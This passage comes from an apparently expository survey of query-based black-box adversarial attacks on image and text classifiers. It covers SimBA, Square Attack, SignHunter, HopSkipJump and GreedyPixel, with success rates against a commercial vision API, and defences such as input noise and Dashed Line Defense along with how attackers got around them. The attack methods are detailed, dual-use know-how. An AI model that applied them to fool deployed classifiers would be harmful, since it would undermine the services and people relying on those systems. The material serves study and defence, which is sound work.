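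Li and colleagues also searched a smaller space. If a share $\rho$ of the gradient's length lies in an $n$-dimensional subspace and the attacker draws probes only from that subspace, the expected similarity becomes $c\rho\sqrt{B/n}$. They report that a subspace with a sixteenth of the dimensions contained half of the gradient and raised the similarity from 0.02 to about 0.06 with 100 probes. The formula gives 0.04 for $\rho = 0.5$, but 0.06 would fit if "half" refers to the squared length.

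In targeted attacks on 50 pairs of ImageNet photographs, 40% of images came within a mean squared error of 0.001 after 5,000 queries when the attack enlarged small random patterns, compared with 16% without this step. After 20,000 queries, the shares were 98% and 84%. A subspace built from 280,000 surrogate gradients did no better than enlarging the patterns.

### Distances after a fixed number of queries

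Chen and colleagues compared three attacks at the same query counts. The table gives median $\ell_2$ distances for ResNets, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Dataset and goal | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, targeted | Boundary Attack | 7.83 | 5.91 | 0.59 |
| | Optimisation attack | 8.21 | 4.76 | 1.06 |
| | HopSkipJump | 2.53 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
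| ImageNet, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| | Optimisation attack | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, targeted | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| | Optimisation attack | 84.38 | 71.83 | 53.78 |
| | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

HopSkipJump was best throughout, with its largest lead at small and medium query budgets. Boundary Attack makes little progress in its first 5,000 queries, probably because it uses each answer only to accept or reject one step, whereas HopSkipJump also uses the failed probes. Sign-OPT is not in this table, but the Sign-OPT paper reports that it was slightly slower than HopSkipJump at first and slightly better in the end.

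Distances reported in different papers are hard to compare. Boundary Attack has a median distance of 2.71 on ImageNet here after 20,000 queries, but Cheng and colleagues measured an average of 5.98 after six times as many. The worst images affect a median less than an average, and the two tests may also have started from different images or scaled the pixels differently.

On CIFAR10, targeted HopSkipJump came close to the white-box attacks with 5,000 to 10,000 queries. Chen and colleagues report similar success on ImageNet with 10,000 to 15,000 queries, but that comparison is between their untargeted attack and targeted white-box attacks, which have a harder task. Their targeted attack on ImageNet did not match the white-box attacks within 25,000 queries.

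Scores help most with targeted attacks on photographs. The score-based NES attack described earlier needed a median of 11,550 queries and stayed within an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05. Targeted HopSkipJump had a median $\ell_\infty$ distance of 0.091 after 20,000 queries. The target models differed, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is much wider than one would expect if each probe were a fifth less accurate.

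### Models without a useful gradient

Label-only attacks have an advantage over gradient attacks on some models with masked gradients. Defensive distillation masks the gradient by training a network so that its probabilities saturate, but it doesn't move the decision boundary. FGSM failed completely on two distilled networks, while Boundary Attack succeeded on both, with perturbations about 8% larger on MNIST and about 50% larger on CIFAR10 than it needed for the ordinary networks.

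HopSkipJump even works on models that have no gradient. Chen and colleagues built a digit classifier that uses a cut-off to turn each pixel into 0 or 1, then passes the result to a random forest, a collection of decision trees. With a cut-off of 0.1, the attack fooled the classifier within an $\ell_2$ distance of 3 on about 96% of images, using 1,000 queries. With a cut-off of 0.5, it needed 3,000 queries to reach that distance on half of the images.

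Randomised models are harder to attack. One defence classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes a majority vote, so the label near the boundary can differ from one query to the next. This made the binary search unstable, so Chen and colleagues had to make it less precise. The attack still succeeded on 82% of MNIST images at an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 0.3 with 2,000 queries.

### Local minima

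An attack that follows the boundary can stop at a point that is closer to the original than nearby boundary points but not the closest overall. Ten runs of Boundary Attack on the same image ended at two different points, but their distances from the original were similar, so the difference hardly mattered in that case.

In other cases it matters a lot. *RamBoAttack* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2021) ran Boundary Attack, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump on many combinations of CIFAR10 images and target classes. It called a combination hard if the adversarial image was still more than 0.9 from the original in the $\ell_2$ norm after 50,000 queries, and all three attacks had such cases. When the goal was to have one picture of a car classified as a dog, the two attacks that estimate gradients made no further progress even with 100,000 queries.

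The starting image also affects the result. For the same image of a car, Boundary Attack ended closer to the original when it started from one picture of a dog, while Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump did better from another. Vo and colleagues know of no way to tell in advance which start is better, and trying several uses up queries.

They blame both the minima and noisy gradient estimates. Better estimates would not get HopSkipJump out of a true local minimum, however, because the line from the original image to the current one is perpendicular to the boundary there. A step along the exact normal continues along that line, and the binary search brings the image straight back. The attacker has to try a different start or a larger change. RamBoAttack makes larger changes by altering one block of the image at a time.

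### Saving queries since 2024

Recent attacks keep the same basic formulations but aim to use fewer queries. *ADBA* (2024) compares two directions without locating the boundary precisely in either. The attacker tests both at the same distance, and if only one changes the label, that direction is better. If both or neither do, the attacker tries another distance. The comparison still usually takes fewer queries than two full binary searches. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) also searches over directions from the original image, and aims to make that search converge faster.

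A surrogate model helps more when queries are very scarce. In *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*, Park, Miller and McLaughlin (2024) used one to guide a label-only attack. With budgets such as 100 and 250 queries, they reported about five times the success rate of the attacks they compared it with. A gain of this size is plausible because HopSkipJump uses 100 queries to estimate the gradient before its first step, and on a photograph that estimate has a cosine similarity of only 0.02 with the true gradient.

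Stopping at the boundary also leaves the adversarial example fragile, because another small change can return it to the true class. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) use this fragility as a defence in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*. When a detector flags an input, the defender runs a white-box attack on it until the label changes, then takes the new label as the correct one. They expect this to be harder for black-box examples that lie some way from the boundary, so an attacker could make correction harder by accepting a slightly larger perturbation that moves the image further into the wrong class.

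## Search without a gradient estimate, from 2019

In 2019, several groups returned to the kind of search that Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan had used in 2016. Gradient estimation had become the standard score-based method by then. They argued that it wastes queries, because the attacker's goal is an image that fools the model and an accurate gradient is only a means of finding one.

On the ImageNet classifiers of the time, the new attacks needed far fewer queries than NES or the bandit attack. They may still estimate the gradient, because testing a small change also measures a slope.

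### SimBA

Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the simplest of these attacks, SimBA. The attacker first fixes an orthonormal basis, which is a set of directions that all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The attack then repeats four steps:

1. Pick an unused direction $q$ at random.
2. Move the image by a step $\alpha$ along $q$ and query it. If the probability of the true class falls, keep the change.
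3. If it doesn't fall, try the same step in the opposite direction and keep that if it helps.
4. If neither helps, leave the image as it was.

Guo and colleagues report that this takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries per update on average. The directions are perpendicular, so kept steps can't cancel one another, and $T$ of them add up to a change of $\ell_2$ size $\alpha\sqrt{T}$.

In the basic version, each direction is one colour value of one pixel. A second version, SimBA-DCT, uses cosine waves that run across the picture. It starts with the smooth patterns in the lowest eighth of the frequencies and adds higher frequencies if those run out. Smooth patterns work for the same reason that tiles do. In a test on a ResNet-50, 98% of the waves lowered the true class's probability when added or subtracted, compared with 73% of the single pixel values.

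Guo and colleagues compared untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, again with a ResNet-50 as the target:

| Attack | Average queries | Average $\ell_2$ size | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 28,174 | 8.27 | 85.4% |
| Bandits, memory and tiles | 5,251 | 5.00 | 80.5% |
| SimBA, pixels | 1,665 | 3.98 | 98.6% |
| SimBA-DCT | 1,283 | 3.06 | 97.8% |

A few difficult images that needed many queries raised these averages. The median SimBA attack used 944 queries with pixels and 582 with waves. In targeted attacks, the pixel attack succeeded on every image with an average of 7,899 queries, while the wave attack failed on about 3.5% of images. Restricting the search to smooth patterns speeds up most attacks but rules out the changes that some images need.

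Guo and colleagues also tested SimBA on Google Cloud Vision, where they tried to remove the top three labels from each of 50 images. The attack succeeded on about 70% of them within 5,000 queries, which cost $7.50.

On the four-input classifier, with all inputs starting at 0.5, a SimBA attack with a step of 0.3 can take exactly the FGSM step. If the attack picks $a$ first, raising it increases the probability of the true class, so the attack lowers $a$ instead. It then raises $b$, which reduces the probability on the first try, and lowers $c$ after first trying to raise it. The probability drops to 0.488 and the decision flips after five queries, not counting the one at the original image.

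With a step of 0.2, the same attack fails. It makes the same three moves, gets no change from $d$, and runs out of directions with the probability at 0.574. SimBA never reuses a direction, so the step size has to be large enough from the start.

### Choosing a corner

*Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon, An and Song, 2019) starts from the geometry of the $\ell_\infty$ budget. The permitted images form a cube around the original, and FGSM steps to one of its corners, changing every value by either $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$. When Moon and colleagues ran PGD to convergence on CIFAR10, most of the changes were also $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$.

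They therefore considered only the corners. The attacker has to choose a set $S$ of values that get $+\epsilon$, while the rest get $-\epsilon$. Trying every set is impossible, because $n$ values have $2^n$ corners, so they used a local search:

1. Divide the change into blocks of 32 by 32 pixels in each colour channel, and set them all to $-\epsilon$.
2. Measure how much the loss would rise if each block switched to $+\epsilon$. Switch the best one, and continue while some switch still helps. This is the insertion stage.
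3. Go through the blocks at $+\epsilon$ and switch any of them back if that raises the loss. This is the removal stage.
4. Split every block into four smaller ones and repeat.

Measuring every block again after each switch would take too many queries. Moon and colleagues instead keep the old measurements in a ranked list and measure only the top block again. If it is still at the top, the attack switches it, and otherwise it moves down the list. This shortcut is exact if the benefit of switching a block can only shrink as other blocks switch. A set function with this property of diminishing returns is submodular. Formally, for any sets $A \subseteq B$ and any element $e$ outside $B$,

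$$F(A \cup \{e\}) - F(A) \;\ge\; F(B \cup \{e\}) - F(B).$$

If a local search on a non-negative submodular function continues until no insertion or removal helps, either the set it finds or that set's complement, which reverses all the signs, reaches at least one third of the highest possible value.

Neural networks don't meet this condition, and neither do much simpler classifiers. Moon and colleagues give a counterexample that uses a linear classifier with two inputs and the usual logarithmic loss. Switching the second input raises the loss by 0.57 if the first is still at $-\epsilon$, but by 1.43 if the first has already switched. The returns grow because this loss gets steeper as the classifier becomes more wrong.

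The paper extends the guarantee to nearly submodular functions by subtracting a penalty, but the penalty is too large for the guarantee to be useful. The penalty is the worst violation for any two blocks, multiplied by a number that grows with the square of the number of blocks. The first round on ImageNet has 192 blocks. If the search's set and the best set each contain half of them and overlap only by chance, the multiplier is about 9,200. A violation of 0.001 would then lower the guaranteed loss by about 3, and the violation in the two-input example is 0.87. To save queries, the attack also makes only one pass of insertion and removal at each block size, so it may stop before reaching the local optimum that the theorem assumes.

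The search can still work well. In the two-input example it finds the best corner, because the best sign for each input doesn't depend on the other. On 100 CIFAR10 images, the full local search reached slightly higher losses than white-box PGD.

The guarantee isn't a reason to avoid gradient estimates either. In *Black Box Submodular Maximization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) used random-direction estimates to maximise continuous submodular functions, and proved that their method comes close to 63% of the optimum with a number of queries proportional to the dimension. However, their functions must never decrease when an input rises, and a classifier's loss doesn't meet that condition.

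On Inception v3, with a perturbation budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries, the search fooled 98.5% of 10,000 ImageNet photographs with 722 queries on average. The bandit attack fooled 94.9% with 1,030, and NES fooled 80.3% with 1,660. In targeted attacks with a higher query limit, the search needed 7,485 queries and NES 16,284, and both succeeded on more than 99% of images.

White-box PGD succeeded on 99.9% of the photographs in the untargeted test, only slightly more than the search. The gap was much wider at a smaller budget of 0.01, where PGD still succeeded on 99.5% but the search dropped to 81.3% and the bandit attack to 72.4%. With a large budget, many corners fool the model, so an attack can succeed with more wrong signs.

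### SignHunter

*There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) also searches for a good set of signs. Its attack, SignHunter, starts with an arbitrary sign for every input value and queries the image that results from a full step of $\epsilon$. It then reverses all the signs at once and keeps the reversal if the loss doesn't fall. It does the same with the signs of the first half of the values, then the second half, then each quarter, and so on down to single values.

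On the four-input classifier with a budget of 0.3, raising all the inputs gives the true class a probability of 0.810. Reversing the sign of every change lowers it to 0.634, so the attack keeps the reversed signs. Reversing $a$ and $b$ together, $c$ and $d$ together, or $a$ alone makes the attack worse. Reversing $b$ alone, on the sixth query, changes the classifier's decision.

If the loss is close to linear within the budget, SignHunter does at least as well as FGSM after completing all its levels. The last level tests every value separately and keeps each reversal only if it doesn't lower the loss, so every sign ends up matching the gradient's. Completing all the levels takes about $2n$ queries for $n$ values, or 536,406 for Inception v3. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly point out that reversing the values one at a time would take only $n + 1$ queries. But the larger blocks help the attack make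 progress early, and in practice it usually succeeds long before it reaches single values.

They argue that looking only for the gradient's signs reduces the number of queries an attacker needs. If each query returned the number of wrong signs, recovering all $n$ of them would take at least $n/\log_2(n+1)$ queries. For Inception v3 that is about 14,900, far fewer than the 268,204 for a full finite-difference estimate. But a real model returns a loss instead of this count, and even this lower bound exceeds the 10,000 queries that most of the tests allow. SignHunter must therefore succeed on photographs with only some of the signs right.

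SignHunter was effective against models that resist attacks from surrogates. One ImageNet classifier, trained on adversarial examples from several other models, misclassified 26.7% of unaltered images. Earlier attacks from a surrogate had raised its error rate only to 33.4%, but SignHunter raised it to 40.6% after 20 queries and 90.8% after 1,000.

It works less well under an $\ell_2$ budget because it always changes every value by the same amount. On a large image, the budget then allows only a very small change to each value, while other attacks can concentrate the change where it has the most effect.

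### Square patches

The *Square Attack* paper uses random search, a method from the 1960s that proposes a random change and keeps it only if the objective improves. The results depend heavily on which changes it proposes. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the attack works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, every colour channel moves by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random.
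2. Choose a square at a random position and a random sign for each colour channel. Set the whole square to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ accordingly.
3. Query the new image. Keep the square if the gap between the true class's score and the highest other score has shrunk.
4. Repeat with new squares, making them smaller over time.

On a 224-by-224 image, the squares shrink from 50 pixels wide to 3 over a 10,000-query attack. Apart from clipping at black and white, the image is always at a corner of the permitted cube. A later square can overwrite an earlier one, so unlike SimBA, the attack can undo its mistakes. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, a larger change in one place requires a smaller one elsewhere, so the attack removes the change from one random window and uses the freed budget in another.

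Square changes work well against convolutional networks because the first layer slides small filters across the image, and each filter computes a weighted sum of the pixels in a small window. A change affects a filter's output most when it covers the whole window, and among all shapes with the same area, a square contains the most complete windows. If the filter is 3 by 3 and the attacker may change 36 pixels, a 6-by-6 square contains 16 complete windows, a 3-by-12 rectangle contains 10, and 36 scattered pixels may contain none.

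This argument assumes that the attacker can match the sign of each pixel's change to the filter's weights. The actual attack uses one sign per colour throughout the square, and a filter whose weights add up to zero would respond to a uniform square only at its edges. The experiments are better evidence for the design. They compared versions of the attack on a ResNet-50:

| Shape of each change | Signs | Starting pattern | Average queries |
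|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | Independent | Stripes | 401 |
| Scattered pixels | One per colour | Stripes | 339 |
| Square | Independent | Stripes | 153 |
| Rectangle | One per colour | Stripes | 93 |
| Square | One per colour | Random | 91 |
| Square | One per colour | Stripes | 73 |

The next table compares the finished attack with its main competitors on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries. The figures for Moon and colleagues come from their own test, which covered only Inception v3.

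| Attack | Failures: Inception v3, ResNet-50, VGG-16 | Average queries: Inception v3, ResNet-50, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 3.4%, 1.4%, 2.0% | 957, 727, 394 |
| Moon and colleagues | 1.5%, –, – | 722, –, – |
| SignHunter | 1.0%, 0.1%, 0.3% | 471, 129, 95 |
| Square Attack | 0.3%, 0.0%, 0.0% | 197, 73, 31 |

SignHunter needed between 1.8 and 3 times as many queries as Square Attack. Some of this difference comes from Square Attack's starting pattern of stripes. On VGG-16, Square Attack's median number of queries was 1, so the stripes alone fooled the model on at least half of the images.

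The same paper tested SimBA-DCT under a fixed $\ell_2$ budget of 5, where it did much worse than in the original experiments. It failed on 12.7% of images for ResNet-50 and 35.5% for Inception v3, while the bandit attack failed on 6.8% and 9.8%. Guo and colleagues had set no fixed limit on the size of the change, so the attack could take as many steps as a difficult image required. With steps of 0.2, a budget of 5 allows only 625 steps. On the images where SimBA-DCT, the bandit attack and Square Attack all succeeded, SimBA-DCT used nearly twice as many queries as Square Attack.

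### Is the search a gradient estimate?

Moon and colleagues object that gradient estimation uses too many queries and depends on settings such as the learning rate. Guo and colleagues argue that the attacker doesn't need to choose the direction carefully when the decision boundary is close. Search and estimation are hard to separate for small steps, though both groups treat them as alternatives. By the linear approximation, a small step along a direction $u$ raises the loss only if the slope $g \cdot u$ is positive. Each accepted step therefore reveals the sign of a directional derivative, and the search amounts to a gradient estimate that keeps one bit per measurement. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly similarly describe SignHunter as a way of estimating the gradient's signs.

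The accuracy of this one-bit estimate follows the same square-root law as before. Suppose SimBA has taken $T$ steps on different pixel values, each with the correct sign. If the derivatives are roughly normally distributed and the gradient has not changed much, the total change has a cosine similarity with the gradient of

$$\cos(\delta, g) \approx 0.80\sqrt{\frac{T}{d}}.$$

This is the formula for label-only estimates at the decision boundary. After 625 steps on a 224-by-224 colour image, the cosine between SimBA's direction and the gradient is about 0.05, so the direction is nearly as rough an estimate as that of NES.

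The convergence bound proved in *Square Attack* depends on the dimension $d$ in the same way as bounds for gradient estimation. The proof covers a simplified random search with an independent sign for each value and no limit on the size of the perturbation. With the best step size and squares as large as the image, the bound on the gradient norm after $T$ steps is proportional to $\sqrt{d/T}$, the rate that Tu and colleagues cite for methods that estimate gradients.

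Search can still save queries because each successful probe is also a step. An NES attack that uses 100 queries per step of 0.01 needs at least 500 queries to reach a perturbation limit of 0.05, while Square Attack is at the limit from its first query. Much of the apparent waste in gradient estimation may therefore come from small steps rather than the estimate itself.

Prior knowledge accounts for another large part of the reduction in queries. With scattered pixels, independent signs and a random starting pattern, Square Attack averaged 393 queries on ResNet-50. Using squares, uniform colours and a striped starting pattern reduced the average to 73. Even without these changes, Square Attack needed fewer queries than the bandit attack, which averaged 727 with tiles and memory, so the search itself has some advantage.

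The two approaches really differ when a step is as large as the whole budget. Changing a value from $-\epsilon$ to $+\epsilon$ compares the loss at opposite ends of the permitted range, where the slope at the starting point may be irrelevant. Suppose that moving one input by $t$ changes the loss by

$$-t + 20t^3,$$

and the budget is 0.3. The slope at the start is $-1$, so FGSM lowers the input by 0.3, and the loss falls by 0.24. PGD with small steps also lowers the input, but stops at $t = -0.13$, where the loss has risen by 0.09. A search that tries both ends finds that raising the input by 0.3 increases the loss by 0.24. No improvement in the accuracy of the gradient at the starting point would have revealed this. (PGD can find it by starting from a random point, but only about 28% of starting points lead there.)

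Using only large steps also has drawbacks. Restricting the search to corners rules out any image that works only with smaller changes, and an attacker who compares only the two ends of the allowed range can't tell whether the loss is higher between them. Even so, Moon and colleagues' attack succeeded on 48.0% of images against an adversarially trained CIFAR10 network, compared with 47.2% for a single 20-step run of PGD. PGD would probably have matched it with more steps or restarts.

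Wang (2022) independently compared Square Attack, a search method, with three gradient estimators in *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis*. All four attacks ran on the same three types of ImageNet model, with 1,000 images, a perturbation budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. On ResNet-50, Square Attack averaged 78 queries and never failed. The bandit attack averaged 854 queries and failed on 3.4% of images, while NES averaged 1,335 and failed on 8.7%. ZO-signSGD, which moves along the signs of a gradient estimate made from random directions, averaged 887 and failed on 7.8%.

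The results for Square Attack closely match the original ones, but the bandit attack failed more than twice as often as in the earlier comparison. This may be because Wang used suggested settings and did not tune them for each model. The estimators would still need to improve greatly to close the gap, since they used 4 to 30 times as many queries as Square Attack across the three models.

Wang also tried changing several squares at once. With 16 squares per query, the average on ResNet-50 rose from 78 to 194. This fits the one-bit view, because a single accept-or-reject decision can't separate the squares that help from those that hurt.

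### GreedyPixel

*GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) went back to changing one pixel at a time. The attacker computes a surrogate model's exact gradient for the image, adds up the absolute derivatives of each pixel's three colour values, and ranks the pixels by this total. For each pixel in that order, the attack queries all eight combinations of $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$ for red, green and blue, and keeps the best one if it improves on the current image.

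Unlike LocSearchAdv, GreedyPixel tests both directions for each colour and never makes the attack worse. It uses eight queries per pixel, one for each combination of directions. If the loss were linear, three queries would be enough to find the best combination, so testing all eight helps only when the colours interact.

One pass over a CIFAR10 image takes 8,192 queries, and one over a 224-by-224 image takes 401,408. After one pass, changing a single pixel may still improve the attack, because changes to later pixels can alter the best choice for an earlier one. Wang and colleagues state that no such improvement is possible after one pass, but this is guaranteed only after a full pass that changes nothing.

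Even then, the result may be far from the best. Two pixels may each reduce the damage if changed alone but greatly increase it if changed together, and a search that changes one pixel at a time will not find the pair. The attack therefore has local optima of its own, although Wang and colleagues claim that it avoids those that trap gradient methods.

On CIFAR10, the attack came very close to white-box results. With a perturbation budget of 4 on the 0-to-255 scale, it fooled an ordinary network on every image, using 1,997 queries on average. Against three adversarially trained networks, it succeeded on 16.4%, 14.0% and 21.3% of images with 20,000 queries, compared with 16.7%, 14.2% and 21.8% for AutoAttack, which had full access to the networks.

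ImageNet photographs were much harder for GreedyPixel. On a ResNet-50 with the same budget, AutoAttack, a white-box attack, fooled the model every time. GreedyPixel succeeded on 60.0% of images within 20,000 queries, enough to test only 5% of the pixels. Its success rate rose to 89.2% with a limit of 50,000 queries and 98.1% with 100,000. It can therefore nearly match a white-box attack on a large image, but few real services would allow that many queries.

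Wang and colleagues also varied only the order of the pixels in the attack. The comparison shows how much worse a greedy search performs when the important pixels are guessed, a question that Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan had left open. Both targets in the table had a limit of 20,000 queries.

| Order of pixels | Average queries, CIFAR10 | Average queries, ImageNet | Success, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
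| Random | 2,220 | 14,149 | 54.9% |
| Best surrogate | 1,997 | 13,152 | 60.0% |
| Target's exact gradient | 1,510 | 7,826 | 86.1% |

The exact gradient helps a lot, even though the attack uses it only to sort the pixels. The best surrogate provides only about a sixth of that improvement on ImageNet. The order matters less on CIFAR10 because the attacker can test every pixel. All three orders succeeded on every CIFAR10 image.

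GreedyPixel's main advantage is that its changes are hard to see. In a study with 30 participants, 49 of 50 ImageNet examples passed as unaltered, compared with 38 of 50 for AutoAttack. Wang and colleagues call it the strongest black-box attack to date, but they did not compare it directly with Square Attack. The published Square Attack results on ResNet-50 use about three times the perturbation budget, so they aren't directly comparable, but Square Attack's average of 73 queries suggests that GreedyPixel would have trouble matching its query efficiency.

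### Replacing words

Greedy search is a natural choice for attacking text classifiers because an attacker can only keep, delete or replace a word, so there is no small step $h$ for a finite difference. Researchers have also used searches over words and word fragments to attack large language models.

A common score-based attack first deletes each word in turn, records how far the probability of the true class falls, and ranks the words by this drop. Starting with the highest-ranked word, it then tries substitutes with similar meanings, keeps the one that lowers the probability most, and moves to the next word until the classification changes.

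Ranking words by deleting each one in turn takes few queries compared with the same task for images. A 20-word review takes 21, including one for the original text, so a black-box attacker can measure the importance of every word directly. But the attack itself replaces words rather than deleting them, and an important word may have no substitute that hurts the classifier's prediction.

Suppose a classifier adds up a score for each word in a review and calls the review positive if the total is above zero. "Superb" scores 2, "funny" scores 1, and the other words together score −1.5, for a total of 1.5. Deleting "superb" would lower the total more than deleting "funny", so the attack replaces "superb" first. The only suitable substitute is "excellent", which scores 1.8 and lowers the total to 1.3. The attack then replaces "funny" with "silly", which scores −0.7, and the total falls to −0.4,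 although replacing "funny" alone would have brought it below zero, to −0.2.

A white-box attacker can compare the substitutions before trying any of them. Neural text classifiers represent each word as a vector of numbers, and backpropagation gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector at each position. If $e_w$ is the vector of the current word, $e_{w'}$ that of a substitute and $g_i$ the gradient at position $i$, the substitution changes the loss by approximately

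$$(e_{w'} - e_w) \cdot g_i.$$

One backward pass therefore gives an estimate for every substitute at every position. In the example above, the total is linear in the word scores, so the corresponding calculation for the total gives the correct drops of 0.2 for "excellent" and 1.7 for "silly".

The vectors of two words can be far apart, however, so the linear approximation may rank the substitutes wrongly in a real network. An attacker who has the model can correct for this by running the most promising candidates through it. A black-box attacker can avoid the approximation by querying every substitution. With 50 substitutes for each of 20 words, choosing the first replacement takes 1,000 queries.

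## Defences that disturb scores or watch queries, from 2019

Unlike a white-box attack, a query attack needs small differences between the returned scores to be accurate, and it needs the model to keep answering hundreds or thousands of nearly identical inputs. The attacker uses the score differences to estimate gradients by finite differences and to decide which changes to keep. Some defenders therefore alter the scores slightly. Others look for the similar queries, as Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan had suggested in 2017.

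### How noise affects estimation and search

Random noise affects a finite difference much as rounding does. If the defender adds independent noise with standard deviation $s$ to every score, a central difference compares two noisy scores and has a typical error of

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,s}{2h} \approx 0.7\,\frac{s}{h}.$$

If the attacker repeats each measurement $n$ times and averages the results, the error shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, but the attack takes $n$ times as many queries.

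In the four-input classifier, noise of 0.02 and a probe of 0.1 give an error of about 0.14 in the estimated slope. The slope for input $c$ is only 0.098, so the estimate has the wrong sign about 24% of the time. With 16 repeats, the error falls to 0.035 and the sign is almost always right, but measuring this slope takes 32 queries instead of two.

Noise affects search methods differently because they act on each comparison separately, whereas an estimator can average many readings before it moves the image. An attacker who lowers $c$ by 0.1 reduces the true class's probability by about 0.01. With the same noise, the comparison of the two scores is wrong 36% of the time, so the attacker rejects a helpful step or accepts a harmful one. If the attacker compares each new proposal with the best score so far, a score that was low only by chance can also block real improvements for the rest of the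 attack.

### Noise in the input

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, put the noise in the input instead of the score. The model classifies $x + \nu v$ in place of $x$, where $v$ is fresh normal noise for each query and $\nu$ sets its size. An attacker who probes with a step of size $\mu$ in a random direction $u$ then measures

$$\frac{f(x + \mu u + \nu v_1) - f(x + \nu v_2)}{\mu}.$$

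They found that the strength of the defence depends on the ratio $\nu/\mu$. The linear approximation shows why. If $g$ is the gradient of $f$, the defender's noise shifts each score by about $\nu\|g\|$, while the attacker's probe shifts it by about $\mu\|g\|$. The gradient's length cancels, and the cosine similarity of an estimate from $q$ random directions becomes

$$\cos(\hat g, g) \approx \sqrt{\frac{q}{d}} \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 2\nu^2/\mu^2}}.$$

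The attacker needs three times as many directions to make up for the noise when $\nu = \mu$, and nine times as many when $\nu = 2\mu$. The threefold increase isn't much of an obstacle, and Qin and colleagues report that NES almost never failed when $\nu = \mu = 0.01$.

An attacker can respond with larger probes, but these make the attack less accurate. When Qin and colleagues raised $\mu$ from 0.01 to 0.05 on ImageNet, NES's failure rate rose from 5.1% to 22.8%. The defender can't keep raising $\nu$ either, since the noise eventually changes the predictions for ordinary images. Qin and colleagues reduce this effect by briefly retraining the model on noisy images. Byun, Go and Kim, in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021), rely on small noise alone, because it hardly affects accuracy on ordinary images.

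Qin and colleagues support the defence by proving an upper bound on the number of queries an attack needs, and this bound grows with $\nu/\mu$. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) point out in *Dashed Line Defense* that only a lower bound would show that attacks must be slow.

*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) tested input noise on an ImageNet ResNet-50 with a limit of 10,000 queries. Noise of 0.01 lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. It reduced SignHunter's success rate from 100% to 64% and the bandit attack's from almost 100% to 53%, but NES still succeeded on 97% of images. A likely reason is that NES took 60 measurements before each step, so much of the noise cancelled, while the bandit attack moves after every two queries.

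Averaging repeated queries also weakens the defence. On a CIFAR10 network with the same noise, Square Attack succeeded on 57% of images with one query per proposal, 77% with five and 83% with ten. Qin and colleagues had argued that averaging would have limited effect, which seems too optimistic for noise this small. The improvement requires more queries, because the number of proposals stayed at 1,000 and the query limit rose to 10,000 with ten queries per proposal.

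### Scores that point the wrong way

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, proposed AAA, a defence that misleads attackers instead of adding random noise. It changes the scores after the model has chosen its label, so the label stays the same. It acts on the margin, the chosen label's score minus the highest other score, which an untargeted attack tries to push below zero.

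The simpler version of AAA divides the possible margins into intervals of length $\tau$ and reverses the slope in each. If the true margin is $b + r$, where $b$ is the start of the interval, the attacker sees $b + \tau - r$. With $\tau = 6$, a change that lowers the true margin from 5 to 4 raises the margin the attacker sees from 1 to 2. An ordinary search therefore rejects the change, even though it is progress.

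An attacker who knows about this can follow the scores in the opposite direction. The second version therefore uses a wave-shaped curve that rises in some places and falls in others. Two groups found in 2026 that attackers can still get past it, because a smooth curve gives a consistent direction within each stretch and an attack can allow for both rising and falling stretches. Dashtbani and colleagues adapted Square Attack in this way, and its success rate on a CIFAR10 network rose from 45.8% to 81.4%, though successful attacks then took 2,946 queries on average instead of 115.

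AAA also benefits ordinary users by adjusting the confidence scores to match the model's actual accuracy more closely. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. In the same study, AAA reduced this error from 0.027 to 0.022. But AAA runs a small optimisation for every query, which takes time.

### Dashed Line Defense

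Fu and colleagues, the other group that defeated AAA, concluded that the relation between true and returned margins must have jumps. Their Dashed Line Defense (DLD) uses the same kind of intervals, with two lines in each:

$$\text{upper: } b + h\tau + (1-h)\,r, \qquad \text{lower: } b + h\tau - h\,r.$$

Here $h$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1, not the probe size. DLD cuts each interval into narrow strips and alternates between the upper and lower lines from one strip to the next. As the true margin shrinks, the returned margin shrinks on the upper line and grows on the lower line.

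With the published settings, $\tau = 6$ and $h = 0.3$, a true margin of 3 appears as 3.9. If the attacker lowers it to 2.85, it moves to the lower line and appears as 0.95, so the attacker accepts the change. Lowering the true margin further, to 2.7 or 2.6, makes it appear as 3.69 or 1.02 respectively. Both values are higher than 0.95, so these real improvements look like setbacks to the attacker.

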